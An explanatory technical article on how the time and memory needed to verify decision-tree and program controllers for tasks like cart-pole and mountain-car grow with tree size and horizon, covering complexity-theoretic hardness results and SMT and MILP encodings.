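# How the cost of verifying tree and program controllers grows with their size

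## Tree and program controllers and the closed-loop verification problem

A control policy, or controller, maps the observed state of a system to an action. For example, it might map the position and speed of a cart to a push left or right. For hard control tasks, the policy is now usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Formally verifying a policy means proving that the system behaves acceptably from every start state in a given set, including states that nobody has simulated. Such proofs are hard to get for neural networks, so researchers have tried replacing the network with a decision tree or a short program and verifying that instead. How far this helps depends on how the time and memory needed for a proof grow with the size of the replacement and the number of steps the proof covers.

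Simulation alone can miss rare failures. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) examined a tree for a pole-balancing task that earned close to the maximum reward in tests. Of 100 million sampled start states, 12 led to a failure within 200 steps, so a test of a thousand runs would almost certainly have found no failures.

### From networks to trees and programs

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, give the usual reasoning for using trees. A tree with enough nodes can represent a complicated policy, and its structure is simple enough for existing solvers to work with. Trees are difficult to train directly, though, so Bastani et al. first train a network, record the action it picks in each state, and fit a tree to the record. This is called distillation, and the tree is a surrogate for the network. Later verification work has often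 used trees produced by their distillation algorithm, VIPER.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argued that if a policy is a short program in a restricted language, existing symbolic techniques for verifying software apply to it. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, had much the same motive. They distilled the networks that steer teams of drones into trees because they considered direct verification of the networks intractable.

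A distilled tree normally only approximates its teacher network, so a proof about the tree does not necessarily hold for the network. Deploying the tree itself removes this problem. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) instead construct a tree that is exactly equivalent to the network, verify the tree and run the network, as described in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*.

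### A tree with five nodes

Much of the evidence on verification cost comes from two small test tasks in Gymnasium, a library of standard environments for reinforcement learning. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* describes one of them, in which a pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track. The controller receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, all of which start between −0.05 and 0.05. It has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps, or 200 in an older version.

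A decision-tree policy is a binary tree whose inner nodes each compare one state variable with a threshold and whose leaves each hold an action. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, verified one for cart-pole that is small enough to write out in full:

- If θ ≤ −0.014, push left.
- Otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

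Negative values mean "to the left", so the tree pushes the cart left when the pole leans left by more than about 0.8 degrees or is swinging left fast enough. Two of the five nodes are tests and three are leaves. The tree does not use the cart's position or velocity.

The states that reach a leaf form its leaf region. Every test compares a single variable with a constant, so each leaf region is an axis-aligned box, possibly unbounded on some sides. Here the boundary θ = −0.014 cuts off one box, and the boundary ω = −0.201 splits the rest into two. Two of the three boxes are assigned the same action, which is also common in larger trees. The nodes in Chang and colleagues' trees instead test weighted sums of the state variables, which gives leaf regions with slanted sides.

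A program controller is a policy written as code, with arithmetic, conditionals and possibly memory or loops. *MoËT* (2019) contains a cart-pole policy with a single conditional. It pushes right if 2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1 and left otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. A tree that tests one variable at a time could only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase of many small boxes.

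Programs can also have memory, like one that Verma and colleagues found for controlling the acceleration of a simulated racing car. Its single if-then-else checks whether the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track. The two branches apply the same formula with different targets for engine speed. The formula combines the current error, the sum of the errors in the last five readings, and the difference between the last two readings. A verifier has to treat stored readings as part of the state, so even a short program can add dimensions to the proof.

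### The closed loop

Taken alone, the five-node tree is a lookup table. Once it drives the cart, each action changes the next state, and the next state determines the next action. Controller and system together make up the closed loop. If f stands for the dynamics (the equations that give the next state from the current state and action) and π for the policy, the loop is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

In the equations that Schilling and colleagues use, the tree makes one decision every 0.02 time units, and its decisions and the cart's motion affect each other within a few steps. Suppose the cart starts at rest with the pole exactly upright. Neither of the tree's tests succeeds, so it pushes the cart right, which tips the pole left at an angular velocity ω of about −0.16. This is still above the tree's threshold of −0.201, so it pushes right again. At the third decision ω is about −0.32 and the tree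 switches to left, and at the fourth it switches back to right. A proof has to follow this switching for a whole set of start states, and different states in the set may switch at different moments.

The start set S₀ contains the states from which the proof must hold, and the horizon T is the number of control steps it covers. König and colleagues write the two standard properties in a form that carries over directly:

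- **Safety:** for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ T, the state sₜ lies in the safe set.
- **Goal:** for every s₀ in S₀ there is some t ≤ T at which sₜ lies in the goal set.

Schilling and colleagues require the system to reach the goal without first entering an error set. They also model the physics as continuous between decisions. This makes the guarantee stronger, because a check at the decision times alone would miss a system that briefly leaves the safe set and returns before the next decision.

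Cart-pole is the usual example of a safety property. For the goal property the usual example is mountain-car, the other Gymnasium task. A car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill within 200 steps. The state has two variables, position x and velocity v, and the action a is 0 (accelerate left), 1 (coast) or 2 (accelerate right). Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* gives the dynamics as

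vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.001(aₜ − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

with limits on both variables. On the steepest part of the slope gravity takes away 0.0025 per step while the engine adds only 0.001. The car cannot simply drive up, and must first back up the left-hand slope to gain speed. The start position lies anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4, and the goal is x ≥ 0.5.

A "verified" cart-pole controller can mean quite different things in different papers. Bastani and colleagues verified 10 steps, using a linear approximation of the dynamics, for a controller that also moves the cart to the right. König and colleagues tried to verify 200 steps with the standard failure limits. Schilling and colleagues proved that the pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright, a much tighter bound. (Their main text prints 0.06 with a degree sign, but the start set contains angles of 0.05 radians, so the bound must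 be in radians too.) For mountain-car, Schilling and colleagues started from positions between −0.505 and −0.445, which is 30% of the standard range. Verification times from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking S₀, T and f.

### One decision or many

A one-decision property concerns a single call to the controller, so it does not involve the loop. The most common is robustness, which means that the action stays the same if every reading is off by up to ε. For the five-node tree at θ = 0 and ω = 0, checking this by hand takes a few seconds. The nearest region with a different action begins at θ = −0.014, so the tree keeps pushing right as long as the readings are off by less than 0.014, but this does not show whether the pole will fall.

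Such questions are easy to answer for trees in general. For each leaf that holds a different action, one finds the point in its region nearest to the given state, then takes the smallest of these distances. This requires solving one small optimisation problem per leaf, with no horizon or dynamics.

Bastani and colleagues did this for a 769-node tree that plays the video game Pong, and verification took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a neural Pong policy, the network verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and failed to finish the fifth within an hour. The tree was faster to verify, but the property covers only a single decision. They did not produce a closed-loop proof for the 769-node tree because they had no equations for the game's dynamics. The closed-loop proofs in the same paper are for a 31-node tree that plays a simplified Pong and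 for cart-pole, where 3 nodes were enough for a perfect score.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the same distinction for neural policies, using the terms "step-wise" and "multi-step". Only three of the verification methods in their table are multi-step. They note that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe, because small errors compound over a long run. When a paper claims that trees are easy to verify, it is therefore worth checking which type of property its experiments covered.

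### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

A satisfiability modulo theories (**SMT**) solver takes a logical formula built from arithmetic constraints such as θ ≤ −0.014. It returns values that make the formula true or reports that none exist. To verify a closed loop, one writes a formula that describes a failure, in which the first state lies in S₀, each later state follows from the one before, and the property does not hold. The formula needs one copy of the controller and dynamics per time step, a construction known as unrolling or bounded model checking. If the formula has no solution, the property is proved. Any solution is a concrete failing run, at least for the dynamics in the formula. In their simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 to find a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle misses the ball. After a repair to the tree, Z3 proved that no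 such case was left.

**MILP.** A mixed-integer linear programming solver maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It returns the best achievable value, or reports that nothing satisfies the constraints. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 can mark which leaf of a tree is active. One can then maximise the pole's angle at step t. If the maximum is below the limit, no start state breaks the limit on that side at that step. The dynamics must be linear or piecewise linear, so verifying cart-pole requires approximating its dynamics first and accounting for the error.

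**Reachability analysis** takes the start set, the dynamics, the controller and the horizon, and computes a sequence of sets, one per step, that together contain every state the closed loop can reach. The tool compares these sets with the unsafe set or the goal set to check the property. Exact reachable sets are rarely computable for nonlinear dynamics, so tools compute over-approximations, which are simpler sets that contain the true ones. If an over-approximation avoids the unsafe set, the true set does too, but if it touches the unsafe set, this may be a false alarm.

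With any of these methods the run may also end without an answer, when the time or the memory is used up.

### Measures of size

| Symbol | Quantity | Five-node cart-pole tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | nodes, counting tests and leaves | 5 |
| L | leaves | 3 |
| D | depth, the largest number of tests on a path from root to leaf | 2 |
| n | state dimensions | 4 |
| T | horizon in control steps | 25 in the proof by Schilling and colleagues, before they extend it to unlimited time |

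For programs, the corresponding measures are the number of lines and the number of conditionals. They are rougher because one line can hold a single comparison or a long formula.

A binary tree with L leaves always has L − 1 tests, so N = 2L − 1 and either number determines the other. (Some authors, including Farooq and Iqbal, count only the tests as nodes.) Depth does not determine size in this way. A full tree of depth D has 2^D leaves, while a lopsided one, where every test has a leaf on one side, has only D + 1. Trees learned from data tend to fall in between. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,801 leaves at depth 15, where a full tree would have 32,768, and about 4,201 at depth 20, where a full tree would have more than a million. An estimate of verification effort based on 2^D would be far too high for these trees.

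L alone may not be a good measure of difficulty. Schilling and colleagues warn that tree size is not necessarily a good guide, because several leaves may share an action and the system may never visit some leaves. Every closed-loop proof also depends on the dynamics and the horizon, however small the tree.

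## What complexity theory proves about the worst case

For a property of one decision by a single tree, the tree's size determines the verification time. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the exact margin of robustness, the distance from a state to the nearest leaf region with a different action, can be computed in time proportional to the number of nodes. One walk through the tree is enough, because each test cuts only one side of the box of states that reach it.

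For neural networks with the common ReLU activation, the same question is NP-complete. **NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. This contrast is good theoretical support for thinking that trees are easier to verify than networks, but it covers only a single decision by a single tree.

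### Sums of trees

Random forests and boosted trees add up one number from a leaf of each tree, and the sign of the total decides the output. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that finding an input with a positive total is NP-complete.

The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a sum of trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Each clause becomes a tree with three tests and four leaves. The one path on which the clause fails ends in a leaf with value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and the other three leaves hold 1. The trees therefore sum to m when an assignment satisfies every clause, and to −m + (m − 1) = −1 or less when any clause fails. So an input with a positive total exists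 exactly when the formula has a solution.

Each of these trees is trivial to analyse alone. The difficulty is that one input has to select a leaf in all of them at once, and K trees with L leaves each allow up to L^K combinations. Many combinations are impossible because their boxes do not overlap. Chen and colleagues use the fact that axis-aligned boxes have a common point whenever every pair of them overlaps, which turns the search into a well-studied graph problem. They obtain a bound on the time of

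min{O(L^K), O((2KL)ⁿ)},

where n is the number of input variables. If n is fixed, the second bound is polynomial. For 100 trees with 50 leaves each and the four variables of cart-pole, the first expression is about 10^170 and the second is 10^16. Both are upper bounds, and practice can be much kinder: a checker in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) needed 56 seconds to go through a test set with 20 trees of depth 10.

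A closed loop creates a similar difficulty with only one tree. The tree selects one leaf at each of T steps, and a single start state has to produce the whole sequence.

### A tree that runs a computer

Schilling and colleagues studied the closed loop with dynamics that are about as simple as possible. Each action is a constant vector, and the system adds it to the state:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + π(sₜ).

The start, goal and error sets are polyhedra, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. The reach-avoid problem is to decide whether every run reaches the goal set without first entering the error set. The paper's Theorem 2 states that this problem is PSPACE-complete when runs must reach the goal within T steps and undecidable when there is no bound. The same holds in continuous time, where each action is a velocity held constant until the next decision.

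**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be strictly larger. The reach-avoid problem is in PSPACE because a procedure can guess a bad start state and simulate the run to check for a violation, storing only the current state and a step counter. Savitch's theorem shows how to remove the guessing while keeping the memory polynomial. The guessed state also fits into that memory, because each test along the run compares a start coordinate plus an accumulated constant with a threshold, and if a system of such constraints has a solution, it has one with few digits.

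Schilling and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE by building a tree that imitates a linear bounded automaton. Such an automaton is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and may not leave the cells that hold its input. Deciding whether it accepts a given word is PSPACE-complete.

The construction numbers the machine's states and symbols from 0 upwards and stores everything in the state of the controlled system. One variable per tape cell holds the symbol in that cell, one more holds the machine state, and another holds the head position. The tree then looks up what the machine should do next:

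1. A chain of tests on the machine-state variable (≤ 0, ≤ 1 and so on) finds the current machine state.
2. Each exit of this chain leads to its own chain of tests on the head position.
3. Each exit from there leads to a chain of tests on the variable for the cell under the head, which finds the symbol.
4. The leaf adds whatever turns the old values into the new ones, so one control step carries out one machine step.

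Schilling and colleagues give the example of a machine that accepts words beginning with 1. It has three machine states (0 for start, 1 for reject, 2 for accept) and four symbols, two of which mark the ends of the tape. For the input word "1", the tape has three cells. The system starts with cells (2, 1, 3), machine state 0 and the head at position 1. These values lead to the tree's leaf for "state 0, position 1, symbol 1". The leaf's action subtracts 1 from the middle cell, adds 2 to the machine state and moves the head right by 1. The machine state is now 2, so the system has reached the goal.

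This tree has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves. The number of nodes grows with the product of the three sizes, not with their sum as the paper states, because every exit of one chain needs its own copy of the next. The depth does grow with the sum, and here it is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 tests. The proof only requires the number of nodes to be polynomial, and a product of three sizes is.

The horizon is much larger than the tree. Schilling and colleagues set the horizon T to the number of configurations the machine can have, because a machine that has not accepted by then must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. In the small example, T is 3 × 3 × 4³ = 576 steps. For a 20-letter word, the same machine needs a tree with 264 leaves, a system with 24 state variables and a horizon of about 1.2 × 10^15 steps. At 50 decisions a second, that run would last more than 700,000 years.

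### How one writes the horizon

Complexity theory measures time against the length of the input, so it matters how the input encodes T. The horizon of 1.2 × 10^15 takes 51 digits in binary but 1.2 × 10^15 marks in unary, which uses one mark per step. The hardness proof works only if T is written in binary, because with unary the translation from automaton to tree would take exponential time.

It also uses only one start state, so there is no set of states to split at the tree's boundaries. Simulating the run would answer the question, and the only obstacle is the run's length. If T is written in unary, the simulation takes time polynomial in the length of the input.

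Writing the horizon in unary is more natural for most practical verification, because benchmark tasks have horizons in the tens or hundreds and a method that unrolls the loop writes out one copy of the tree per step. Hardness then comes from the set of start states rather than from the horizon.

Suppose that the dynamics are linear for each action, or piecewise linear. Then unsafety, the existence of a failing run within T steps, is in NP. The certificate is a list with one leaf for each step up to the failure. If the dynamics have several linear pieces, it also names the piece that applies at each step. Once the list is fixed, no branching remains. If leaf i gives the update s ↦ Aᵢs + bᵢ and has the leaf region Rᵢ, a failure at step t along the leaves i₀, …, iₜ₋₁ has to satisfy

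- s₀ ∈ S₀,
- sₖ ∈ Rᵢₖ and sₖ₊₁ = Aᵢₖsₖ + bᵢₖ for every k < t,
- sₜ ∈ the unsafe set.

All of these are linear constraints if S₀ and the unsafe set are polyhedra. Checking whether any states satisfy them means solving one linear program, which can be done in polynomial time. (A strict test such as x > c needs an extra variable for the margin, which the program maximises.) With the five-node cart-pole tree, a linear approximation of the dynamics and T = 25, the certificate is a list of 25 leaves and the linear program has 26 × 4 = 104 unknowns. Checking one list is quick, but there are 3^25 lists, about 850 billion.

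The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of search in every case. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proves NP-hardness for systems with only two state variables. The proof is a reduction from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target.

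A simplified version of their construction works for a tree with constant actions. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6, and the target, which is the unsafe sum, is 8. The system has a step counter, a running sum that starts at 0, and a variable y that starts anywhere between 0 and 1. At the first step, the tree tests whether y ≤ 0.5. If so, it skips 3. Otherwise, it adds 3 to the sum and subtracts 0.5 from y. The next two steps do the same for 5 with the threshold 0.25 and for 6 with the threshold 0.125. From y = 0.8, the tree adds 3, adds 5 and skips 6, so the sum is 8. Every selection of numbers corresponds to some starting value of y, so some run reaches the unsafe sum exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. For k numbers, the tree needs about 2k leaves and the horizon is k.

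Bazille and colleagues require the system's map from one state to the next to be continuous, which makes their proof harder. A tree switches abruptly between actions, so the simplified version of the proof does not need continuity.

Unsafety is therefore NP-complete when the horizon T is written in unary, and safety is coNP-complete. A failing run is a short certificate of unsafety that is easy to check once somebody has found it, but nobody knows a general way to certify safety that is equally short. Bazille and colleagues show that the goal property is also coNP-complete. They leave open how hard their problems become when T is written in binary.

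In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a concurrent paper by OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with v variables requires time 2^(cv) for some constant c > 0. NP-hardness therefore no longer implies an exponential lower bound based on that conjecture. The completeness and undecidability theorems still hold, and Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for subset sum.

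### No bound on time

Without a horizon, three state variables are enough to make the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every tree. Schilling and colleagues prove this with a two-counter machine, which has two counters that hold whole numbers and a program of numbered instructions. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will stop.

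The three state variables are the counters c₁ and c₂ and the number of the current instruction. A chain of tests on the instruction number selects a subtree, which depends on the instruction. For instruction number k acting on c₁, the subtrees are:

| Instruction | Test | Added to (c₁, c₂, instruction number) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 1 to c₁ | none | (1, 0, 1) |
| Subtract 1 from c₁ unless it is 0 | c₁ ≤ 0 | if true (0, 0, 1), if false (−1, 0, 1) |
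| Jump to instruction j if c₁ is 0 | c₁ ≤ 0 | if true (0, 0, j − k), if false (0, 0, 1) |
| Stop | none | (0, 0, −k) |

The goal set consists of the states where the instruction number is 0, because it reaches 0 only when the machine stops. A program with p instructions gives a tree with at most 2p leaves.

This proof needs counters that can grow without limit. If every variable had a bound, a run from one start state with constant rational actions could visit only finitely many states, so a simulation would eventually reach the goal or repeat a state. With richer dynamics, reachability can be undecidable even when the variables are bounded. Bazille and colleagues cite earlier proofs of this for piecewise linear maps that never leave the unit square. Those proofs store an unlimited tape in the digits of a coordinate. If the system rounds its state to a fixed number of digits after every step,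 the problem becomes decidable, and Bazille and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete.

Results of this kind predate interest in tree policies. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli considered systems that move at a constant velocity inside each polyhedral region and change direction at the borders. They found a decision procedure for two dimensions and proved undecidability for three or more. A tree with constant actions produces similar motion, but the direction changes only at the next decision, so the two-dimensional procedure does not carry over directly.

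*Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 1997) proves that basic questions about stability and controllability are undecidable or NP-hard for simple classes of nonlinear systems. One of these classes involves even less branching, with the state space divided into two half-spaces and a different linear system in each. A tree with a single test can produce this kind of closed loop. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues) shows that no algorithm can decide whether all runs of a piecewise linear system in two or more dimensions converge to zero. The maps in this result may be discontinuous, like those that a tree produces.

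Reachability is already undecidable for nonlinear systems with no controller, as Schilling and colleagues note, so the controller hardly matters to the theoretical worst case for these systems.

### From the worst case to a given tree

A complexity class describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows within an infinite family of problems. A given tree with given dynamics and T = 200 is a single problem, so none of these theorems predicts how many seconds a verifier will need for it. The hard cases are also unusual. The automaton construction needs a state variable for every tape cell and an extremely long run. The subset-sum construction needs only three variables, but its horizon grows with the list of numbers and its thresholds halve at every step. Mountain-car has two variables, and its tree was not designed to encode another problem.

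The number of leaves does not distinguish hard cases from easy ones. The tree for the 20-letter word has 264 leaves, far fewer than the drone policies of Farooq and Iqbal have. For fixed T, trying every sequence of leaves takes time polynomial in L, but the polynomial has degree T, so this method is impractical at 200 steps.

Theoretical speedups can be equally uninformative about practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to improve on exhaustive search.

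Closed-loop verification without a time bound is undecidable for neural networks as well as trees, because systems controlled by a network can also simulate any computer, as Schilling and colleagues point out. A single tree has a proven advantage only in the one-decision question. Any advantage in the closed loop has to come from the particular trees, systems and horizons that people verify, and from how well the tools exploit them.

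## How large the SMT and MILP formulas become

With ∧ for "and", the unrolled formula for T steps has the form

Start ∧ Step₁ ∧ Step₂ ∧ … ∧ Step_T ∧ Failure.

Each Step contains one copy of the tree and one of the dynamics, and Failure is the negation of the property. If a copy of the tree takes C symbols and a copy of the dynamics takes F, the formula's length for T steps is about T × (C + F), where only C depends on the tree.

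### The tree as a logical formula

The usual SMT encoding has one constraint for each path from the root to a leaf. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, define it for sums of trees. For the five-node cart-pole tree the constraints are:

- θ ≤ −0.014 → a = left
- θ > −0.014 ∧ ω ≤ −0.201 → a = left
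- θ > −0.014 ∧ ω > −0.201 → a = right

All three implications must hold. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so in any state two of them hold automatically and the remaining one determines the action.

Bastani and colleagues print a weaker formula, which joins the implications with "or" instead of "and". If a pole is upright and at rest, the condition in the first line is false, so the first implication is true, and that makes the whole disjunction true. The formula then places no restriction on the next state. A solver could let the system jump from a safe start straight to a failure, and it would find a spurious counterexample for any controller with two or more regions. Bastani and colleagues did obtain proofs, so their code presumably used the correct form, with "and".

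Their formula also merges the tree and the dynamics into one list of regions. This is correct but can make the formula larger than necessary. If the dynamics have P linear pieces, the merged list can have up to L × P entries, whereas separate constraints for the tree and the dynamics need only L + P.

Every encoding of the tree has L − 1, or (N − 1)/2, different threshold tests per step, but the number of literals (occurrences of a test, its negation or an action) depends on the encoding. In the path encoding, a leaf at depth d contributes d tests and one action, so the total is L plus the sum of all leaf depths, which is at most L × (D + 1). The five-node tree has 8 literals in this encoding.

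Nested if-then-else terms avoid repeating the tests near the root. The same tree becomes

a = if θ ≤ −0.014 then left else (if ω ≤ −0.201 then left else right),

with one entry per node, so N in total. To turn this into clauses, one can give each node a true-or-false variable for "the run passes through here". Two implications per test pass this value down to the children, and one per leaf sets the action. The total is 8L − 5 literals at any depth.

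For a full tree of depth 7, the node encoding is barely smaller than the path encoding, with 1,019 literals compared with 128 × 8 = 1,024. For a lopsided tree that also has 128 leaves, the path encoding grows to 8,383 literals while the node encoding stays at 1,019. Trees learned from data fall between these two cases. For the 4,201-leaf drone trees of depth 20, the path encoding has at most 88,221 literals and the node encoding has 33,603.

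As an example, Chang and colleagues convert a neural network with one hidden neuron into an equivalent tree with three leaves. The network's formula has eight literals and an extra variable for the neuron's output. The tree's formula has no extra variable and only four literals, partly because two of its leaves share an action. Each further neuron in a network adds another such variable, while a tree's tests always refer directly to the state.

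### The tree in a mixed-integer program

MILP has no "or" and no implications, so binary variables have to do their work. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, use one per leaf, and the constraints of a leaf apply only when its variable is 1. In the closed loop there is one binary variable per leaf and step. Let zᵢ be the variable for leaf i at a given step, cᵢ the leaf's action, and lᵢⱼ and hᵢⱼ the lower and upper bounds of its region in state variable j. With linear dynamics, the constraints for the step are:

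- z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L = 1, where every zᵢ is 0 or 1
- sⱼ ≤ hᵢⱼ + M(1 − zᵢ) for every leaf i and every upper bound of its region
- sⱼ ≥ lᵢⱼ − M(1 − zᵢ) for every leaf i and every lower bound of its region
- a = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c_L z_L
- s′ = As + Ba + d, where s′ is the next state

M is a large constant, hence the name "big-M". If zᵢ = 1, the term with M vanishes and the state must lie in region i, while if zᵢ = 0, the term is so large that the bound has no effect. MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so a state exactly on a threshold may count as belonging to either neighbouring leaf, which can cause a false alarm but never a false proof.

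M must be at least the greatest distance the state can lie beyond the bound. Cart-pole has failure limits for the cart's position and the pole's angle, but none for the two velocities, so whoever sets up the MILP has to work out how large the velocities can become within T steps.

A leaf region never needs more than 2n bounds, where n is the number of state variables, because the smallest upper threshold and the largest lower threshold for each variable describe it completely. For example, if the path to a leaf contains the tests ω ≤ 5, ω ≤ 2 and ω ≤ 1, only ω ≤ 1 matters, because it implies the others. A leaf at depth d has only d tests on its path, so it needs at most min(d, 2n) bounds. With four state variables, a leaf at depth 20 needs at most 8 bounds.

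This limit relies on each test involving a single variable. The slanted boundaries in *MoËT* and in the trees that Chang and colleagues construct are linear inequalities in several variables, and one such inequality does not generally imply another. A leaf at depth 20 may therefore need all 20 inequalities on its path, each with up to n terms.

### A depth-7 tree over 200 steps

König and colleagues tried to verify depth-7 trees on cart-pole for 200 steps using reachability analysis. The same task illustrates how large a solver's formula would be, since a full depth-7 tree has 127 tests and 128 leaves.

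| Part of the formula | Per step | 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold tests | 127 | 25,400 |
| Literals in the path encoding (SMT) | 1,024 | 204,800 |
| Leaf binaries (MILP) | 128 | 25,600 |
| Region bounds with big-M | at most 7 × 128 = 896 | at most 179,200 |
| Region bounds in projected form | 8 | 1,600 |

The last row refers to a more compact encoding from Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*. Instead of separate bounds for every leaf, it has two constraints per state variable:

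l₁ⱼz₁ + … + l_Lⱼz_L ≤ sⱼ ≤ h₁ⱼz₁ + … + h_Lⱼz_L.

When one zᵢ is 1 and the others are 0, only the bounds of leaf i remain. There are few constraints, but each has up to 129 terms for the depth-7 tree. Over 200 steps they have about 206,000 terms in total, compared with up to 358,000 in the big-M version, so the number of terms falls by a much smaller fraction than the number of constraints.

Another common encoding has a binary variable for each threshold instead of each leaf. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) includes constraints that keep these variables in order, since a value below one threshold is also below every higher one. Fixing one variable can therefore determine many others. This encoding uses 127 binaries per step instead of 128. In a closed loop, each binary also needs two big-M constraints to link it to the state.

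None of these numbers is large for a modern solver. In Biggs and Perakis's experiments, a random forest with eight trees and five input variables had 22,832 binary variables for its leaves, nearly as many as the cart-pole formula. With the projected encoding, the commercial MILP solver Gurobi took 8.5 seconds on average to find the best input for forests of eight trees.

### Linear control laws and fewer binaries

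Some trees hold a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action. Bastani and colleagues trained a three-node cart-pole tree whose leaves compute the force as a weighted sum of the state variables. The SMT encoding changes only in that a leaf's constraint ends in a = kᵢ·s + cᵢ, which is still linear.

In MILP, the action becomes a sum of terms zᵢ(kᵢ·s + cᵢ), and each contains products of a binary and a continuous variable. One way to remove the products is to apply big-M again:

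−M(1 − zᵢ) ≤ a − kᵢ·s − cᵢ ≤ M(1 − zᵢ).

This adds two constraints per leaf and step for each component of the action, or 51,200 for the depth-7 example. Each leaf can instead have its own copy of the state, which equals s if the leaf is active and 0 otherwise. The example then needs 128 × 4 × 200 = 102,400 variables for the copies. Biggs and Perakis note that such formulations often perform poorly because so many of the variables are zero.

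Numbering the leaves in binary allows far fewer binary variables. Each digit gets a 0-or-1 variable, so 128 leaves need 7. The leaf variables zᵢ become continuous, and for each digit, the sum of the zᵢ whose number has a 1 in that place must equal the digit's variable. Once all seven digits are fixed, only one zᵢ can be nonzero. The example then has 1,400 binary variables instead of 25,600, but they still have 2^1400 possible settings, as many as there are sequences of 200 leaves. The region bounds also remain.

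### From formula size to search

All these encodings grow in proportion to T, and for a fixed number of state variables the MILP version also grows in proportion to L. The number of leaf sequences grows as L^T. For the depth-7 example it is 128^200, or about 10^421. Whether a solver finishes depends on how many of these sequences it can rule out at once.

Most leaf sequences are impossible, and some are easy to exclude. For example, no cart-pole run can begin in the five-node tree's middle leaf, because that leaf requires ω ≤ −0.201 and ω starts at −0.05 or above. This comparison removes a third of the 850 billion sequences for 25 steps. Leaves are harder to exclude at later steps, because the possible states depend on earlier actions and the solver has to check longer chains of constraints.

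SMT solvers take this further with conflict-driven clause learning, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*. The SMT solver fixes the outcomes of some tests and passes them to a linear arithmetic solver, which checks whether any numbers satisfy them. If none do, the SMT solver adds a clause that forbids the combination and backtracks. If the conflict involves only the leaves at steps 50 and 51, the new clause excludes all 128^198 sequences with that pair at those steps. The same pair at steps 80 and 81 involves different variables and normally needs its own clause. If a conflict depends on the whole history since the start, the clause may exclude hardly more than one sequence.

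MILP solvers first relax the problem by letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If the relaxed problem has no failing run, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and repeats the procedure on both.

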